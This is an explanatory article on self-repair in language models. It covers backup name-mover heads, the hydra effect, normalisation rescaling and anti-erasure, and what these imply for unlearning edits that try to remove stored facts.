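# Self-repair and backup circuits as evidence of redundant fact storage in language models

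## What happens inside a language model when it recalls a fact, and what does an ablation measure?

In self-repair, later parts of a large language model change their output after an earlier part stops working, which partly preserves the model's answer. Researchers observe this by switching off one component during a run and finding that the answer suffers less than the size of that component's contribution would suggest. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) named one form of self-repair, in which a later attention layer contributes more after an earlier one is disabled.

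Self-repair matters for attempts to delete knowledge from a trained model, because a fact that survives the loss of one component might also survive an edit aimed at that component. Whether it would depends on how the network compensates for the loss. Understanding this first requires knowing how a model gets from a name in a sentence to a fact about the person.

### One prompt through a transformer

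A language model should complete the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" with "baseball". The prompt comes from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements originally meant for testing edits to language models. McGrath and colleagues ran such prompts through a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which is a transformer, like nearly all current language models.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on it keeps one running vector for each token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The prompt then passes through a stack of layers (32 in this model), and each layer adds two things to the stream at every position: the output of an attention sublayer and the output of a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. If *z*ₗ is the vector after layer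 *l*, *a*ₗ the attention output and *m*ₗ the MLP output, then

*z*ₗ = *z*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

Each layer adds to this sum without overwriting earlier contributions, so a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares the stream to a bank of sliders, where each slider stands for some property of the text and the attention heads and MLPs write to the stream by moving the sliders.

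An attention sublayer consists of many parallel attention heads. At a given position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, takes a weighted sum of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the stream at the given position. Heads are the only components that move information between positions, so anything the model retrieves at "Wagner" has to pass through at least one head to affect the prediction after "of". An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a weight matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

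After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position. Chinchilla divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then rescales each entry by a learned amount. Many other models use a similar step called LayerNorm. The model then multiplies the result by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Finally, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

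Because the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, we can split the logit of "baseball" into a contribution from each component, provided we hold the normalisation factor fixed. This technique is called direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) relies heavily on it, and most measurements of self-repair start from it.

### From the subject to the answer

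Much of what *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the "canonical picture" of factual recall comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). In that account, early MLP layers at the subject's last token ("Wagner", or its last piece) add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream, regardless of which relation follows. Information about the relation ("plays the sport of") moves to the final token. Attention heads there then extract from the enriched subject vector the attribute that matches the relation, and the model outputs "baseball".

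The evidence came from blocking parts of the computation in two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), on about 1,200 queries each that the models answered correctly. When Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, and the drop was largest in earlier layers, which is the basis for the claim that the relation arrives first. To see what the subject vector contained, they projected it onto the vocabulary and counted how many of its top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2, zeroing the early MLP outputs cut this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

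Extraction was less uniform. In GPT-2, the model's answer was the top token in the attention output at the final position, in at least one layer, for 68.2% of the queries. The same was true of the MLP output for 31.3%, with some overlap. The account therefore describes the usual route. In a sizeable minority of cases, the model used other routes, or ones that projection onto the vocabulary, which is only an approximation, does not detect.

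The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind traced a much narrower task in more detail, using 1,500 athletes whose sport (baseball, basketball or American football) the open model Pythia 2.8B could name. The first two layers gather the pieces of the name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then convert the name into a representation from which a simple linear function can recover the sport. This works fairly well even when the model sees only the name. Several attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt, and the most important is head 20 in layer 16. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards at the name's last token with a linear readout built from that one head's weights, accuracy on the three sports fell only from 100% to 98%.

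A *store* is the set of weights that turns a subject into information about it. For the athletes, the store is mainly MLP layers 2 to 6. A *reader* is a component, such as head 20 in layer 16, that carries stored information to the position where the model produces its answer. A *path* is a route from the subject to the answer through one store and one or more readers.

Independent paths are hard to count because heads that raise the same answer can depend on each other. In the athlete task, six heads all raise the correct sport, but the second to sixth most important get much of their effect from what the most important one, head 20 in layer 16, has already written at the name's last token.

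Nor does a component that raises "baseball" necessarily carry anything about Honus Wagner. Chughtai and colleagues, also working mainly on Pythia 2.8B, found several mechanisms whose outputs add up to the answer:

- Subject heads read attributes from the subject and pay little regard to the question. One of them extracts "basketball" from Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country.
- Relation heads raise many answers of the right type, so that a prompt about a sport lifts tennis, golf and football along with the correct one, whoever the athlete is.
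- Mixed heads do both, drawing on the subject and the relation.
- MLP layers at the final position also boost answers that fit the relation.

Each of these mechanisms is weaker than their sum, and most cannot produce the answer alone. If a relation head grew stronger after another head failed, the logit of "baseball" would rise without the model using any more knowledge about Wagner.

Some attention heads that read out a fact also store part of it. Geva and colleagues inspected the heads' weights and found, for 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head whose own parameters mapped the subject to the attribute. An edit confined to MLP layers would not change that head's weights.

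Researchers partly know how far this account extends to other models. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two active sites in every language model it tested, one in early layers at the subject's tokens and one in middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. The components that matter at the early site vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and confirmed the role of early MLPs in the GPT family and most LLaMA models. In Qwen models and several DeepSeek models distilled onto a Qwen base, early attention layers also mattered greatly. The study's methods did not always agree on these models. Restoring the early attention outputs in a corrupted run helped a good deal, but severing them did little harm, and only blocking them completely caused a large loss.

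Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025) acknowledges that how MLPs encode facts remains unclear, even where the MLPs clearly matter. Researchers therefore identify a store by its effect on the residual stream. A store need not be a compact region of the network, and recent work suggests that recalling a single fact usually takes several layers.

### Removing a component

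An ablation replaces a component's output during a run, and the rest of the network computes with the replacement. The weights don't change, so later runs are unaffected. Researchers commonly choose among three kinds of replacement.

*Zero ablation* replaces a component's output with zeros. It is the simplest method to implement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. If a head always adds some constant amount, zeroing it gives later layers an input that never occurred in training. *Mean ablation* instead uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. *Resample ablation* uses the component's output on another prompt, such as one about a different person.

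Mean and resample ablation keep the network closer to its ordinary states, but they also remove less. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these methods delete the information that varies across the reference prompts and preserve whatever is constant. If the replacement activations come from prompts that all ask for an athlete's sport, the ablated head loses the information that the answer is baseball but may keep the information that the answer is a sport. If they come from arbitrary text, the head probably loses both. Two experiments can therefore ablate the same head in the same model and remove different information.

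McGrath and colleagues regard resample ablation as probably the most principled option, because every replacement is an output that the network really produces. The method is noisy because a single replacement prompt may happen to favour or disfavour the answer, so they used 15 alternative prompts. Resample ablation runs the model once with each replacement and then averages the results, whereas mean ablation averages the outputs first and runs the model only once.

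### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component can raise an answer's logit directly through its own output, or indirectly by supplying something that later components use. The *direct effect* is only the first of these, the amount that the component's own output adds to the logit with all other components held fixed. For the answer "baseball", it is the dot product *w · c*, where *c* is the component's output at the final position and *w* is the row of the unembedding matrix for "baseball", adjusted for the normalisation step.

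The *total effect* of ablating the component is the change in the answer's logit when later layers are free to respond. It should be at least as large as the direct effect, because the ablation removes the component's direct contribution to the "baseball" logit and should also somewhat impair later components that depended on its output. If the total effect is smaller, something in the later layers has made up part of the loss.

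Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn this comparison into a formula:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the correct token's logit after the ablation minus its logit before, and ΔDE is the corresponding change in the ablated head's direct effect. Under resample ablation with unrelated text, the replacement output has a direct effect near zero, so ΔDE is roughly the original direct effect with its sign reversed.

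In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. If later components don't respond, removing the head should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means later changes have made up for three-fifths of the head's direct effect.

| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | Nothing downstream makes up for the loss |
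| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the answer scores higher without the head |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Breakage: later components also work less well |

Rushing and Nanda do not count the last case as self-repair. A negative value has a different meaning for a head that lowers the correct token's logit in the intact model. Because the head's direct effect is negative, removing it should raise the logit. If downstream components respond by holding the logit down, the value is negative even though nothing has broken.

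Only components at the final position can have a direct effect on the answer, because the output of components at earlier positions has to pass through an attention head first. The MLP layers that enrich the vector at "Wagner" therefore have a direct effect of zero, however much the answer depends on them, and the formula would return their total effect. So the formula measures self-repair only for readers and other components at the end of the prompt, and any conclusion about stores needs further argument.

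### What an unlearning edit has to reach

An *unlearning edit* is a change to a trained model's weights meant to remove chosen knowledge. Unlike an ablation, it is permanent, and it must leave the model's other knowledge intact. Edits to single facts can be very small. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes one that alters a single MLP layer. The method computes one vector for the subject and another for the new fact, then changes the layer's output matrix just enough that the first vector produces the second, disturbing other associations as little as possible. This replaces a fact rather than deleting it, but an unlearning edit of the same kind would also assume that recall depends on a place one can find and change.

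Redundancy casts doubt on that assumption. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, report that for most facts they examined, more than one set of layers sufficed to produce the answer. An edit that disables one route may leave another working. But "redundant" can mean at least three things, and what an edit would have to do is very different for each. Suppose again that a head with a direct effect of 0.5 fails and the logit of "baseball" drops by only 0.2.

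The missing 0.3 may come from a *second store*, another set of weights that also turns "Honus Wagner" into "baseball" and whose output has more effect when the usual path fails. If so, the model holds the fact twice, and an edit that destroys one store leaves the other intact.

The recovery after an ablation may come from a *second reader of the same store*. Another head reads "baseball" from the same enriched vector at "Wagner" and contributes more when the first head is ablated. An edit aimed at the readers would then have to disable both heads, while an edit that destroyed the store would remove the information they both read.

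The recovery may instead be a compensating output with no spare knowledge behind it. In the intact model, a late MLP layer might have been lowering the "baseball" logit by 0.3 in response to the head strongly raising it. Ablating the head also removes this reduction, so the logit recovers by 0.3. In that case, there is no additional copy of the fact for an edit to find.

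## What happens when a component that helps recall a fact is removed?

Researchers first saw a model recover from an ablation in a task that involves no stored fact. McGrath and colleagues then found a similar recovery in factual recall when they disabled whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda found it on ordinary text when they disabled single attention heads. The three experiments removed different components and measured recovery in different ways, so their numbers are hard to compare directly.

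### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small chooses between two names at the end of a sentence, a task they called indirect object identification. One of their prompts is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary", the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, with 12 attention heads in each. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the two logits was 3.56, and the team used this logit difference to measure the effect of each ablation.

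They found the responsible heads with a method they named path patching. First they ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, then on the same sentence with three unrelated names, where no name is the obvious answer. Then they reran the original sentence with one head's output replaced by its output from the three-name run, but only along routes to the logits that pass through no other attention head. If the logit difference fell, that head had been helping the model predict the right name. MLP layers along those routes could still respond to the swap, so the result isn't quite the direct effect defined above.

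Three heads near the end of the network, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, did the most to raise the logit of the right name. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice and steer attention away from it. The team also used the three heads' weights to check whether they copy names in general. When it simulated one of them attending fully to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called these three the name-mover heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit.

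To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they had found all at once. They used mean ablation over the three-name sentences, which removed the particular name from the heads' outputs but kept the information that a name belongs there. The logit difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.4, which was much less than expected.

They then repeated the path patching on the ablated model. Several heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main sources of the answer, and the team labelled eight of them backup name movers. The choice of eight was partly arbitrary, since it took in every head with an effect above 2% that didn't already belong to another group. In the intact model, the eight heads behave quite differently from each other:

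| Backup heads | Behaviour before the ablation |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it, much like the name movers |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and favours that name |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" |

Half of the backup heads already resembled name movers before the team ablated anything. After the ablation, the two heads that opposed the answer lowered "Mary" less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it. The 5% figure reflects all of these changes, so we can't attribute the whole recovery to the backup heads.

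Rushing and Nanda later ran the model on more general text and found cases where the backup heads moved names even though nothing had been ablated. "Backup" therefore describes a head's role in one task, and the same head may have an ordinary role in others.

Wang and colleagues' full circuit for the task has 26 heads, including the backups. They tested whether it was complete by ablating the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model. If the circuit contained everything relevant, the ablations should have affected both equally. The effects were roughly equal when the team ablated random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for sets that would make the two differ most, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit still lacked something that mattered under those ablations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses the problem of recovering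 such backups.

This task can't show that a model stores anything twice, however many backups there are, because the prompt already contains the answer. The name movers and the backups most like them all read "Mary" from the same place in the sentence.

### The hydra effect in factual recall

McGrath and colleagues came across self-repair while working on automated ablation studies. Their prompts, unlike those about Mary and John, require a fact that isn't in the text, such as Honus Wagner's sport. They ran 1,209 of these Counterfact prompts through their 32-layer Chinchilla model and measured the importance of every attention and MLP layer in two ways.

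The researchers measured the layer's direct effect and total effect on the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. They found the total effect by resample ablation, replacing the layer's output with its outputs from 15 other prompts in the dataset. They subtracted the average logit over the whole vocabulary from that token's logit, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

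For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect on the answer, which is a sign of self-repair. The two effects were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, so how strongly a layer promoted the answer was a poor predictor of what would happen without it.

#### Which layers respond

To find out why, the team ran the intact model on a prompt and recorded each layer's direct effect. It then ablated one layer, let the rest of the network compute as usual, and recorded the direct effects again. Information only flows forward, so the ablation can't affect earlier layers. Any change in a later layer's direct effect is a response to the ablation.

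In one example, when the team ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than in the intact run, while the other attention layers barely changed. This is the hydra effect in the narrow sense, where one attention layer contributes more after another is removed.

In the intact run, many of the later MLP layers lowered the answer's logit, an effect McGrath and colleagues call *erasure*. With layer 18 ablated, they followed the same pattern from layer to layer but lowered the logit by less, which Rushing and Nanda call *anti-erasure*. Both anti-erasure and the hydra effect leave the answer with a higher logit than it would otherwise have had, but only the hydra effect involves another attention layer increasing its contribution.

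In the single examples, the ablated layer's direct effect fell to about zero on average over the 15 substitutes, as intended, but the results varied widely from one substitute to another. McGrath and colleagues described this first evidence as largely anecdotal and then ablated every layer on every prompt.

#### How much of the answer comes back

For each ablation, they added up the changes in all the later layers:

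compensation = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

The sum covers every attention and MLP layer downstream of the ablated one. For an ablated attention layer, this includes the MLP in the same layer, which runs afterwards. The team then fitted a line for each ablated layer, with one point per prompt, to see how compensation depended on the direct effect that the ablation removed.

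At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. If an attention layer had been adding 1.0 to the logit of "baseball", ablating it would have lowered that logit by only about 0.3. The slope of the fitted line stayed below one for every ablated layer past layer 13, so compensation was typically incomplete.

The paper's other prominent number, 92%, is the share of variance that the fitted line explained at layer 23, where the fit was best. It measures how predictable the response was from one prompt to the next, not how much of the answer came back. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt, the line would explain 100% of the variance even though the model had recovered very little.

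The relationship did not hold for early or very late layers. Ablating an early layer did a lot of damage, but early layers have almost no direct effect, so later layers had little direct loss to make up. Ablating a very late layer removed a direct effect, but few layers remained after it to compensate.

The kind of response also depended on the depth of the ablated layer. After ablations in earlier layers, changes in attention accounted for considerably more of the compensation. By layer 22, changes in the MLP layers had become the better predictor. At layer 23, where compensation was the most regular in the experiment, nearly all of it came from MLP layers suppressing the answer less. McGrath and colleagues attribute the 92% at layer 23 to "the Hydra effect", but very little of the compensation there fit the narrow sense of that term, in which one attention layer takes over from another.

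The 70% figure also combines both kinds of response, so it is an upper limit on how much other attention layers took over on average. It does not measure the share of a fact that the model can recover from somewhere else.

#### What the ablation left untouched

Each ablation replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer only at the last token of the prompt, such as "of" in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The same layer still ran normally at "Wagner", as did the early MLP layers that turn the name into information about the player.

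Ablations at "of" could not change the vectors at the earlier token "Wagner", because attention heads never read from later positions. With attention layer 18 ablated at "of", the heads in layer 20 could still read the same information from "Wagner" as in the intact run. The experiment therefore tested the loss of part of the readout while the stored information remained fully available, so it can't show whether the model holds a second copy.

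When McGrath and colleagues ablated every MLP layer, one at a time, they again replaced the layer's output only at the last token. An MLP layer that helps to store Wagner's sport does so at the name's position, where these ablations changed nothing.

The design also didn't show how attention layer 20 compensated for the loss of layer 18. It may only have raised the answer's logit, or it may also have supplied other information that later layers would normally get from layer 18. McGrath and colleagues thought that telling these apart would require ablating several layers together. Because they studied whole layers, they also couldn't tell which heads responded, or whether the same heads would respond on other prompts.

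Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, can't explain self-repair in general, because the Chinchilla model recovered despite having been trained without it. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout produced GPT-2's backup heads.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a large change, and Counterfact prompts are an unusual kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads and used text from The Pile, the large general collection on which the Pythia models were trained. They tested seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families, the largest with 7 billion parameters, using a million tokens for most models and fewer for the largest ones.

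Many attention heads in Pythia-1B showed partial self-repair on average, as measured by the formula given earlier. Even some heads in the last layer did, although they have no later attention or MLP layer to compensate for them. Part of the repair must therefore come from the final normalisation step.

Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all tokens can hide what a head does. Rushing and Nanda repeated the measurement on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. In all seven models, ablating many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair on these tokens, while ablating heads in early layers tended to cause breakage.

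The repair was incomplete on average and very uneven. Rushing and Nanda plotted the outcome of removing each of four heads in Pythia-410M for 5,000 individual tokens. Heads 20.6 and 22.11 showed repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. For heads 20.14 and 23.1, there was no clear relation between the head's direct effect and the damage from removing it. The result for 20.14 is more surprising because that head often has a substantial direct effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may compensate almost fully for losing this head.

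On some tokens, repair more than offset the loss of the head's effect, so the correct token scored higher without the head. If later components only held a spare copy of the head's contribution, we would expect them to restore at most what was lost. The overcorrection suggests that at least some of the repair depends on other changes in the network.

#### Why there is no single percentage

Rushing and Nanda found that expressing the repair as a percentage of the head's direct effect often produced meaningless values, because the direct effect is close to zero on most tokens. If a head adds 0.01 to a logit and later changes add 0.2, the repair comes to 2,000%. A few such tokens can dominate the average.

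They could make the percentages look more reasonable by keeping only tokens with large direct effects and capping each value at 100%, but both steps change the result, and capping also hides cases in which the model overcorrects. They therefore warn against treating any such figure as precise.

Rushing and Nanda also explicitly reject the idea that models repair the direct effects of all late heads by 70%. McGrath and colleagues' 70% is an average over whole layers in the middle of one model, on prompts about facts, so the two findings are compatible, but the figure shouldn't be applied to a particular head or fact. Rushing and Nanda had expected single heads to give cleaner results than whole layers, because they thought removing a layer was too drastic a change, but the results for single heads were still noisy.

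This unevenness is a practical problem for anyone planning to edit a model. Removing a head can affect the model's answers to two prompts very differently, even when the model uses that head for both, so a test on one prompt doesn't establish how much of the answer will survive on another. The average over many prompts is also a poor guide to the worst case, in which the removal leaves the answer intact.

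Self-repair is more common for some kinds of heads than others. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that models don't seem to repair *previous-token heads*, which carry information from one token to the next, or *induction heads*, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Their study measured only the repair of direct effects, so it provides little evidence about heads whose main job is to supply other heads with information.

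Much of ordinary text requires no particular fact to predict, since the next token may be a comma or a name that appeared a sentence earlier. Self-repair is common there too, so finding it on a prompt about Honus Wagner is weak evidence that the model stores his sport more than once.

### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the hydra experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The best estimate of how much other components compensate during factual recall still comes from one 7-billion-parameter model described in 2023.

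The closest recent experiment is in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), which tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all from 2024. Each model judged whether factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed only in the attribute they asserted.

In each model, researchers identified one or two MLP neurons that strongly supported the correct verdict. They adjusted these neurons in steps rather than only switching them off, moving each from its normal value through a neutral midpoint to its value on the opposite statement. The full change removed between 53% and 57% of the margin by which the model favoured the correct verdict. The researchers also measured how 81 later components responded at each step. Of these, 52 counteracted the signal from the main neurons,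 and this effect weakened as the signal did.

This resembles the MLP response that McGrath and colleagues saw, and it appears in four model families. But we can't extend the proportion of 52 in 81 to the rest of the network, because Ahmad and colleagues had chosen components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The task also differs, because a model judging whether a statement is true is given the proposed answer, whereas a model completing the Honus Wagner prompt has to produce "baseball" itself. The experiment therefore shows that newer models compensate when they use factual knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much of a recalled answer would remain after a layer is removed.

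Other recent work suggests that layers in many models normally oppose each other, even when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the output of each layer on about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They compared these outputs using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and sometimes reached −0.4, which means each layer partly undid what the previous one had just written. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average.

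When Patrawala and colleagues changed one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer in these models should therefore weaken the correction that follows it, which may explain some of what looks like repair.

It is unclear how much these corrections between neighbouring layers contribute to the recovery of a fact. Patrawala and colleagues compared whole output vectors, and most of a layer's output may be irrelevant to the answer to a given prompt. The corrections were strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, while the erasure that McGrath and colleagues described occurred mainly in late MLP layers. GPT-2 models, where Wang and colleagues found the first backup heads, show no such corrections, so they can't explain every case of self-repair.

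## Why do later layers compensate?

An answer can recover after an ablation even if no other component takes over the ablated component's role. Some of the recovery comes from the normalisation step at the end of the network, and some from components that suppress the answer less after the ablation. In other cases, a later head seems to take over. All these mechanisms can act on the same prompt, and none requires a second stored copy of the fact.

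### Rescaling by the final normalisation

The final normalisation divides the vector by a scaling factor, *S*, proportional to the vector's length. If removing a head makes the vector shorter, *S* falls and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda found that this effect accounts for a substantial part of self-repair, although they had expected later attention heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all of it.

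They derived its size for the simplest case, a head with no attention or MLP layer after it. Let *r* be the final vector, Δ*h* the change in the head's output, and *w* the unembedding row for the correct token. The token's logit is *w · r / S* before the ablation and *w ·* (*r* + Δ*h*) */ S′* afterwards, where *S′* is the new scaling factor. Subtracting the first from the second gives

Δlogit = (*S/S′* − 1) × logit + (*S/S′*) × ΔDE

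The first term is the gain from enlarging the original logit. The second is the loss of the head's direct effect, which the same rescaling slightly enlarges.

Suppose "baseball" has a logit of 12, and ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 shrinks the scaling factor so that *S/S′* is 1.02. The first term adds 0.02 × 12 = 0.24, and the second subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.23. The 2% change in scale makes up for almost half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, of which the head supplied only 0.5.

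This kind of repair multiplies the contributions to every token by the same number, so a wrong answer with a logit of 2 also rises, by 0.04. It uses no information about Honus Wagner. Apart from any constant terms in the model, rescaling can't change the order of the candidates, so if "football" has overtaken "baseball" after an ablation, normalisation won't reverse that.

The vector usually gets shorter because components tend to write in similar directions. If the final vector has length 100, a head's output has length 5, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.4, removing the output shortens the vector to about 98.1, which gives a ratio close to the 1.02 in the example. If the output were at right angles to the vector, removing it would make the vector very slightly longer. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the shortening is greatest where a head strongly promotes the correct token, since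 other components are probably promoting it too.

One test ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The normalisation's scaling factor fell on 90.66% of those tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. The attention and MLP sublayers of each layer run in parallel in this model, so only the normalisation could have responded to ablating a head in the last layer. Zero ablation doesn't always have such an extreme effect. For one head in GPT-2 small, all three methods changed the scaling factor by similar amounts.

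Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, subtracted the sum from the total self-repair, and attributed the remainder to normalisation. They again used only the top 2% of tokens, and they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Because the repair from normalisation is often larger than the head's whole direct effect, an average of 30% under these limits could mean that normalisation fully repairs the loss on about 30% of tokens and does little on the others. They treat the number as a rough indication that the mechanism is important.

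The 30% is also a share of the direct effect, although the paper's introduction describes it as a share of the self-repair. If total repair restored 60% of a head's direct effect, and normalisation restored 30%, normalisation would account for half of the repair.

Experimenters can remove this contribution by holding the normalisation's scaling factor fixed during the ablation, but the factor is not held fixed when an edited model runs normally. If an unlearning edit permanently disabled the head, the normalisation would rescale the remaining vector in every run, and the logit of "baseball" would fall by less than the head had contributed.

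### Components that stop opposing the answer

Anti-erasure produces self-repair only if the opposing component responds to the ablated one. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to the logit of "baseball" and a later neuron, responding to that head, subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head then lowers the logit by only 0.3. If an earlier component instead drove the head and the neuron independently, the neuron would still subtract 0.7 after the ablation, and the logit would fall by the full 1.0.

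McGrath and colleagues had observed this response in whole MLP layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes one number from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back to the stream. To find the neurons responsible, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They took the tokens where that layer repaired the most and, for each one, identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair.

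On most of these tokens, the neuron lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised the logit, often by a lot, so measuring only the layer's total effect would have missed the neuron's negative effect.

A few neurons often account for much of the repair. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in more than 40% of cases a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that the top few neurons could often account for the vast majority of their layer's repair.

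The rest of the layer also changes. In the four models examined, roughly 40% of the neurons changed their direct effects slightly, and these changes largely cancelled out. In Llama-7B, only the strongest of the top neurons worked against the answer before the ablation, with a negative direct effect on a typical token.

The neurons also differ from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each of the selected tokens in Pythia-160M, and no neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists, so it would be hard to prevent anti-erasure by removing a fixed handful of neurons. This may not matter much for unlearning, since a neuron that only suppresses "baseball" can't supply that answer if everything that promotes it is gone.

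#### Copy suppression

Attention heads can oppose an answer too. The best-known example is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that lower the logit of "Mary" in the task about Mary and John. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied it in *Copy Suppression* (2023). According to Ahmad and colleagues' summary of that paper, the head suppresses whichever token the model is currently predicting.

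Reduced suppression explains part of the recovery that Wang and colleagues saw when they ablated the three name-mover heads. Without those heads, the residual stream that reaches head 10.7 contains a weaker prediction of "Mary", so head 10.7 suppresses that prediction less. This restores some of the lost logit even though no other head has copied the name.

But reduced suppression can't be the whole explanation. Head 10.7 went from lowering "Mary" to raising it, whereas a component that only stops suppressing an answer should end up with an effect near zero. The positive effect must have another source, such as a different signal that the head also responds to.

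### A later head takes over

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show how fading opposition differs from a takeover. An early component writes *x*, which normally equals some input *u*, and a later component adds *f*, so the output is *x + f*. If *f* = −*x*, the later component cancels *x*, and the output is zero with or without the ablation. If *f* is zero while the early component works and equals *u* when it is ablated, the output is always *u*. The ablation doesn't change the output in either case, but the later component produces *u* by itself only in the second.

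The *iterative inference hypothesis* is one possible explanation for why a network would contain components that can compensate but normally don't. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a running guess at the next token, and each layer improves it slightly. Many components in different layers can then do similar work, and a component acts only if that work still needs doing.

On the Honus Wagner prompt, the stream might contain a signal that the next word should name his sport. The earliest head able to act on that signal would read "baseball" from the vector at "Wagner" and write something that marks the task as complete. If researchers ablated this head, the signal would remain in the stream, and a later head with the same ability would act on it by reading "baseball" from the same store.

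Rushing and Nanda present several pieces of evidence for the hypothesis, which they consider speculative. Models build up their predictions gradually and can remain fairly accurate without their final layer. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers begin to copy names when they receive the residual stream that the earlier name movers normally read. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal and that something in the layers between them usually removes it. The test can't identify what removes the signal, because it amounts to zeroing every attention head and MLP layer in between.

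They also tested whether heads respond to their own output. They added a head's output to the stream that the head reads, then ran the head again. One head in GPT-2 medium then contributed less to the correct token, and the drop was proportional to how much of its output they had added. We would expect this if the head's output signals that the task is complete. But other heads contributed more when they received their own output, and some showed a mix of both responses, so the signal can't be a general feature of attention heads.

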